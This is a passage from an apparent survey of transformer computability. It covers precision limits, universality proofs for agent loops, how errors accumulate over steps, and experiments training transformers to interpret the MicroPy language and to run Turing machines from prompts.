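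A transformer with fixed precision can't even do arithmetic on inputs of arbitrary length. In the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, every additional 1 changes the answer, but beyond some length the model can't tell different numbers of 1s apart. This happens because RoPE marks positions with rotations, which begin to repeat when the angles have a limited number of digits, and because very small attention weights round to zero.

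Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the output of an L-layer transformer by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the model. The reason is that softmax spreads attention more thinly as inputs grow. If every score is between −5 and 5, the most that one token can receive is about half the attention among 22,000 tokens and 1% among 2.2 million. A single changed digit in a very long sum therefore has almost no effect on the scores for the next token, although it should change the answer. No fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length and keep its top choice ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin.

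The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because it allows for a model whose margin shrinks towards zero. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether an infinitely precise transformer of this kind is Turing-complete without further conditions. The formula also doesn't show where problems start in practice, because C may be enormous.

The universality of prompted Gemini is compatible with these results, even though its precision is fixed. Qiao and colleagues assume that the model reads the whole input and everything it has written, while the Lag system shows Gemini only a few symbols at a time. A 2026 position paper by Cui, Wei and He is about this dependence on context management. With a fixed window and ordinary generation, no model could be universal. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full windows. If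 it always picks the most likely token, it must eventually return to an earlier window and then repeat itself forever.

Qiao and colleagues avoid the limit similarly, using an agent. One transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and simple tools store the result in an external memory and start the next round. They proved that for any Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same outputs, with fixed precision in both transformers. Each round carries out one step of the Turing machine. The transformers only need to reproduce the machine's finite table δ, because the memory handles storage and the loop repeats the steps.

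An experiment with 1,300 arithmetic expressions compared agents with models that answered in one response. At each step, the agent chose an operator, calculated that part and put the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, agents based on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air did better than the single-response models by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points. For GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 over all expressions, but badly formatted or cut-off answers rose from 11 to 90. The agents probably did better because doing one small calculation at a time is easier, since the expressions are far too short for the theorem's limits to be the likely cause.

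The table lists the assumptions behind the main results.

| Result | Attention | Precision | Position information | Context or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, limit of one pass | Softmax | Grows with log of length | Any simple encoding | Whole input |
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Exact fractions | Exact functions of the position number | Unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, chain of thought | Hard, with ties shared | Grows with log of length plus steps | Strict causal mask | Unlimited |
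| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows with log of length | Relative encoding, for arbitrary strings | Unlimited |
| Giannou and colleagues | Sharpened softmax | Enough to tell addresses apart | Binary address for each cell | Fixed for each transformer |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini's own | Ordinary hardware | Gemini's own | Short window on an unlimited queue |
| Ito and colleagues | Hard mask, no softmax | Exact whole numbers | Bracket counts | Whole expression |
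| Qiao and colleagues, agents | Softmax | Fixed | RoPE | Unlimited external memory |

### What training finds

A proof of universality shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't consider training, so it gives no reason to think that training will find them. The construction by Pérez and colleagues is therefore not evidence about what GPT-2 has learned. A proof that no weights can do a task also covers trained weights, so the TC⁰ result does apply to GPT-2.

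Ito and colleagues trained their architecture from random weights, on expressions nested only one or two levels deep. The model learned logical expressions in 9 of 10 runs, and those 9 runs gave the correct answer for every test expression from 3 to 30 levels deep, including some over 7,000 tokens long. Training recovered exactly the hand-set values for counting brackets, though the attention weights often differed from the hand-set ones. Most of the algorithm was already built into the architecture, including the grouping, the replacement of each group with its value and the rule for stopping.

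A standard looped transformer with softmax attention had to learn those parts itself. It had the same training data and the correct number of passes. With learned position encodings, it scored 100% on logical expressions two levels deep but only 55% at three levels, where guessing would give 50%. On an arithmetic version of the task, its score fell from 100% to 10%, which is chance. Two other position encodings did little better.

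*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a similar gap for tracking five shuffled objects. A looped transformer with one pass per symbol had enough depth for an exact method. It was exact on 68.2% of strings of length 40, within its training range, but on none of length 1,000. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers failed even within the training range. The TC⁰ limit can't explain this failure, because the models that Li and colleagues trained on the same task were almost perfect up to their training length.

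Qiao and colleagues present a theorem that, under certain conditions, a trained transformer with unlimited precision has zero probability of computing arithmetic correctly at every length. One condition is that the trained weights follow a continuous distribution, so that no exact setting has a positive probability. Another limits how many different ways the model may write out its steps for a given input. The researchers consider the conditions reasonable, but computers store weights with finitely many digits, so the first can't literally hold for a real model. The theorem also counts a model as a failure if it makes any mistake, even if the first occurs on a sum a billion tokens long.

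## Do trained transformers execute programs they have not seen?

The model that Ito and colleagues trained learned one procedure, simplifying expressions, whereas a general computer has to run any program it receives. When researchers say a model handles unseen programs, they may mean one of three things. The model may get new data for a program it already knows, such as two numbers it has never added before. It may have to run a known program for longer than it did in training. Or it may have to follow a new program given in its input. Only the third tests whether the model works as an interpreter, which is software that reads another program and carries it out.

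### One algorithm per model

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, tested new data and longer runs. They trained transformers to write out an algorithm line by line, with each line a slightly changed copy of the one before, much as a Turing machine changes one cell of its tape at a time. For 4324 + 139, the first three lines are

4324+139

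432e+13j (1,3)

43c+1d (0,63)

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark where the model is working. In the second line, it adds 4 (e) and 9 (j), writes 3 and carries 1. In the third, it adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, which it writes in front of the 3.

The models mostly copy text, so the researchers chose a position encoding known to help transformers copy long strings. In the addition model, six of the 16 heads in each layer could attend only to the nearest few tokens, and the others could attend anywhere but had no position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. Other models multiplied 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy.

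Hou and colleagues also wrote a RASP program that can simulate most Turing machines by this kind of copying. It finds an earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and uses the text there to work out what should come next, much as an induction head does. It can fail if the same n tokens occur twice.

Each of these models had learned only one algorithm. The researchers also trained models on ten random Turing machines, but each model learned a single machine's rules from examples and received only the tape as input. The models predicted their machine's next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The test covered only single steps, and Hou and colleagues warn that errors might accumulate over many steps.

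### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

| Accuracy per step | 128 steps | 1,000 steps | 7,552 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
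| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

A model can therefore be almost perfect on single steps and still be useless for long programs. The last column is the length of the longest run in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct attempt so far to train an interpreter.

### Erasing finished work

Long runs cause another problem. In an ordinary chain of thought, every step stays in the context, so a long calculation eventually fills the window, and the model has to find what it needs among more and more old text. Xu and colleagues avoided this with a method from Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*. The model writes markers around each piece of work, and a simple outside procedure deletes the work once it is finished:

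α call β ⇒ γ return becomes α γ

Here α is everything before the call, β is the work and γ is its result. Calls can be nested, as in most programming languages. The result can also be a new call, so a loop replaces its old call on each pass instead of adding another.

One task Yang and colleagues used was deciding whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true. With ten variables, erasing reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. On a related task, deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula, a model that kept all its work was right 50% of the time with ten variables, which is about chance. With erasing, accuracy was 100%. These models, too, learned a fixed algorithm for each task, and only the data was new in the tests.

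### How MicroPy runs a program

Xu and colleagues put the program in the transformer's input. They designed MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language with procedures, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. It has no built-in arithmetic. A binary number is a chain of objects, one for each bit, and the program has to include the steps for adding such numbers.

At each step, the model receives the procedure definitions, the current values of variables, any pending changes to objects, and a stack of unfinished calls. It then writes one small change. Some changes are retrievals, which look up a definition or a value elsewhere in the context. Others are rewrites, which replace an expression with a simpler one, as when If(true, A, B) becomes A.

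Suppose the input defines two procedures, same(x) = x and not(p) = If(p, false, true), and asks for not(same(true)). The table simplifies the run by combining several MicroPy steps in each row. The symbol ▸ marks an open call, and square brackets hold the values of variables.

| Context before the step | What the model does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| not(same(true)) | Opens a call for the inner expression | Rewrite |
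| not(same(true)) ▸ same(true) | Looks up "same" and sets x to true | Retrieval |
| not(same(true)) ▸ [x = true] x | Looks up x | Retrieval |
| not(same(true)) ▸ [x = true] true | Returns true, and the inner call disappears | Rewrite |
| not(true) | Looks up "not" and sets p to true | Retrieval |
| [p = true] If(p, false, true) | Looks up p | Retrieval |
| [p = true] If(true, false, true) | Chooses the first option | Rewrite |
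| [p = true] false | Returns false, and the call disappears | Rewrite |

Only "false" remains at the end. The process does not depend on what "not" means in English. If the input had defined not(p) = p, the same kinds of step would have returned true.

MicroPy has only a few retrieval and rewrite rules, so a model that has learned them all can in principle run any program whose unfinished work fits in its window.

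### Training on random programs

Xu and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 10 layers and 59.5 million parameters to predict single steps of program execution. One generator produced random programs, ran them with an ordinary interpreter and turned the steps into training examples. Random programs rarely reach some arrangements of unfinished calls, so a second generator started from a particular arrangement and built a program that would produce it. The programs did nothing useful, and their runs lasted at most 128 lines. Training used about 500 billion tokens over 250,000 updates.

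For the test, the researchers wrote programs for six tasks by hand. In the last two tasks, a formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables.

| Task | Size of input | Test programs | Longest run, lines | Largest context, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 422 | 725 |
| Flip bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 572 | 774 |
| Add | 2–10 bits | 9 | 2,365 | 1,514 |
| Multiply | 2–10 bits | 9 | 7,552 | 2,197 |
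| Check a proposed solution to a formula | 2–4 variables | 36 | 628 | 1,398 |
| Find a solution to a formula | 2–4 variables | 180 | 5,020 | 2,091 |

The model predicted every token correctly in all 224,708 steps, so its output was always identical to a correct copy. It therefore makes no difference whether each test step starts from the model's own previous output or from a correct copy, though it would matter a great deal at 99.9% accuracy.

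If the steps were independent, a perfect score on 224,708 of them would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 75,000. At that rate, a run of 7,552 lines would still succeed about 90% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because a multiplication repeats the same few operations thousands of times. Other programs might also expose errors that these did not.

### What was new in the test

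The test combined all three kinds of novelty, but to different degrees. The programs were new to the model and, unlike the random ones in training, did something useful. However, the 252 test programs cover only six tasks, and the nine multiplication programs seem to differ only in the length of the numbers. The same researchers also designed the language, the training generators and the tests.

The longest run was about 60 times longer than the longest in training, but Xu and colleagues point out that the input for each step always fits within the 4,096 tokens used in training. The input at step 7,000 of a multiplication can look much like the input at step 70, because the outside procedure has already removed the finished work. In the length generalisation discussed in earlier sections, a model had to handle a longer input all at once. This result doesn't show that the model can do this,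 but it suggests that breaking a long problem into short ones of a familiar size is a good way to avoid having to.

The model also had to be trained on every kind of step. Xu and colleagues describe two failures of models whose training data had gaps. In one, the model had to merge two lists of changes into a list of 52, longer than any in training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, then wrote "obj182" instead of "obj47". The right name was in the input but wasn't among the model's ten most likely choices. The rest of the output was correct, so the mistake would have been easy to overlook.

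The other model's training included no procedures without arguments. On a program that used one, it got seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps, and the program failed. Xu and colleagues had expected both problems and included such cases in the main model's training, and that model handled them correctly. A person who understood copying or procedure calls would not need separate practice for these cases. The main model's perfect score therefore depends on how well its designers anticipated the kinds of steps the test programs would need.

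The researchers also trained the main model only once, so they don't know how often training would succeed. The test used numbers of at most 10 bits, or 1,023. The vocabulary has a fixed number of names for objects and attributes, so a program that needs more objects than there are names for cannot run, even if it would fit in the window.

### Is the computer the model or the whole system?

Without the outside procedure, the transformer would write one step and stop, or keep adding text until its context window was full. Xu and colleagues ran the same test programs with and without the procedure and found that runs that kept all earlier text could exceed 4,096 tokens before they finished.

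The outside procedure, though, only finds the markers the model has written, deletes the work between them and calls the model again. It has no rules for interpreting "If" or selecting which definition to look up, and it would work the same way for another language. The model has to select the next operation, find the right values and determine when a call is finished.

The trained transformer is comparable to an ordinary processor, which also needs memory and a mechanism that starts the next instruction. In this comparison, the computer is the transformer together with the procedure that manages its memory. This combined system is similar to the agents that Qiao and colleagues proved universal, except that the transformer learned its rules in training. The model's task is harder than looking up one of the 2,027 rules in the Gemini experiment, because it must find definitions and values in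 contexts that vary from program to program.

Xu and colleagues present their result as evidence that a transformer can learn the rules of a universal language within a finite window. They say it doesn't show that the transformer would be correct on runs of arbitrary length.

They also did not examine the model's attention heads, but its behaviour suggests that heads might look up definitions and variables by name. Looking up a definition resembles induction. Looking up a variable is harder, because the same name may have several values and the model needs the one from the most recent call. Wu and colleagues identified heads that follow chains of variables in a smaller language, but it is unknown whether MicroPy's interpreter works in a similar way. Xu and colleagues plan to release the trained model, which would let others patch a value in one call and see which heads carry it to the next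 step.

### Learning from a program's output

Xu and colleagues compare their work with a 2024 study by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained sequence models on the output of random programs for a simple universal machine, not on the programs' steps. The models had to predict the next symbol from the ones a program had already produced, without seeing the program. This tests whether a model can guess a hidden pattern, and a model could do well at it without being able to follow written instructions.

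Xu and colleagues also discuss Neural Computers, a 2026 project by Zhuge and colleagues. Its models train on records of inputs and outputs and learn basic operations for controlling a computer in text-based and graphical interfaces. MicroPy is narrower, but its rules are exact, so researchers can check every step.

### Interpreters written directly into the weights

In 2026, several developers built transformers that run programs without learning to. The company Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly into a seven-layer transformer. WebAssembly is a low-level language that C programs can be translated into. According to *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the transformer runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

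Like the transformer that Pérez and colleagues designed, this one looks up memory cells in a growing record of its own steps. Each of its heads uses keys with only two numbers, and an entry for cell j has the key (2j, j²) with a negative sign on the second number:

key = (2j, −j²), query = (i, 1)

score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The post omits the minus sign from the key, but the stated result requires it. The score is highest when j equals i. If the program needs cell 3, the entries for cells 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Because the keys are points in a plane, a geometric search can find the highest score without checking every entry, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. The method relies on hard attention, since softmax would mix in the neighbouring cells.

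*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a looped transformer with eight layers and 22 kinds of instruction, while the simplest machine by Giannou and colleagues has only one kind. The program and its data sit in a table of fixed size, so running for longer doesn't require more memory. As in the earlier machine, rounding prevents small numerical errors from building up. A model that writes tokens gets a similar benefit, because small differences in its scores have no effect unless they change which token scores highest, but a wrong token is not corrected.

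Both transformers can run new programs without changing their weights. But like the constructions in the previous section, they aren't evidence about what transformers learn through training.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) shows that calculated weights can do much better than trained ones. Sah wrote circuits for exact arithmetic directly into two existing language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The models then solved 99.2% and 100% of problems with six-digit numbers, compared with 42% and 62% when the same models were fine-tuned on 12,800 examples. These are fixed circuits for arithmetic, not interpreters, but *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that put a whole processor into a language model with 4 billion parameters.

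### Teaching language models what code does

Large language models learn programming mainly from the text of programs. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) argues that this teaches them which pieces of code tend to occur together but not what the code does, so they often write programs that look correct but fail. One remedy is to train them on execution traces, which record how the values of variables change as a program runs.

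Meta trained its Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on a large number of records of Python programs running and of agents working in software environments (FAIR CodeGen Team, *CWM*, 2025). This training took place between general training and fine-tuning. The model can simulate Python code step by step, and its context window holds up to 131,000 tokens.

MicroPy and the Code World Model were built for different purposes. Xu and colleagues wanted a model that follows a few rules without error. Meta mainly wanted a model that writes better code because it can predict what the code will do. An occasional error in a simulated run may do little harm if the prediction still helps the model find a bug, but it would make the model unreliable as an interpreter.

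### Running a Turing machine from a prompt

General-purpose models can also receive a new program in a prompt. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) gave four commercial models the rules of 116 random Turing machines. The machines had two, four or eight states and stopped after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to carry out a step in seven stages but included no worked example. After each step, a checking program compared the model's tape with the correct one and either prompted the model to continue or ended the run.

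All four models became much less reliable after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct by step 60. Lima and colleagues describe this as getting a transition right only about 25% of the time, which understates the model's accuracy. A run ends at the first mistake, so the figure is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. If a quarter of runs have no mistakes after 60 steps, the average accuracy per step is about 97.7%, since 0.977⁶⁰ is roughly 0.25. The model usually follows the rules of a program it has never seen, but not reliably enough for a long run.

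Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps, and only when the prompt included the whole conversation. Accuracy was lower when Lima and colleagues sent just the instructions and the current tape. They suggest that the model's earlier steps serve as examples. Erasing finished work did help Xu and colleagues' model, but they had trained it to work from the shortened context, while the commercial models had to learn the task from the prompt.

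These results are not an upper limit on what language models can do. The tested versions date from June 2025 to April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Lima and colleagues also left nearly all settings at their defaults, and the models differed in how much they wrote. When the prompt contained no history, Gemini wrote about five times as much text as GPT-5.4 for each token it read. Writing more isn't enough, though, since DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote even more than Gemini and did worse.

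### Failing to follow a given algorithm

Accumulating errors also bear on a dispute that began in 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed when the puzzles became large enough, and it did so at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm. The researchers thought this suggested that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution.

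Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the models ran out of room to write all the moves and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. Models could solve larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

That reply shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out move by move. The original result also doesn't show that they stopped following it. A puzzle with n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The share of puzzles solved would fall sharply even though the model followed the algorithm equally well throughout. To tell whether a model stopped following the algorithm or only made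 occasional errors, researchers need to measure how accurate each move is, and whether that accuracy falls as the puzzle gets larger or the text gets longer.

According to *LEAD* (2026), more recent studies suggest that models often fail on long tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out steps, not because they can't plan. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but these still add up. The paper concludes that a model can carry out a long task reliably only if the task is broken into parts. MicroPy's training breaks tasks up in this way.

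A model can also leave the steps to ordinary software. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 steps from the test programs. Claude chose to write and run its own MicroPy simulator in Python, and 72.6% of its answers matched exactly. This doesn't measure how well Claude can execute a program by hand, and Claude could have solved the underlying arithmetic and logic problems easily with standard tools. Using software protected it from random slips but not from misunderstanding MicroPy. Its errors came from places where its simulator didn't follow the language's rules, especially those for combining changes to objects.
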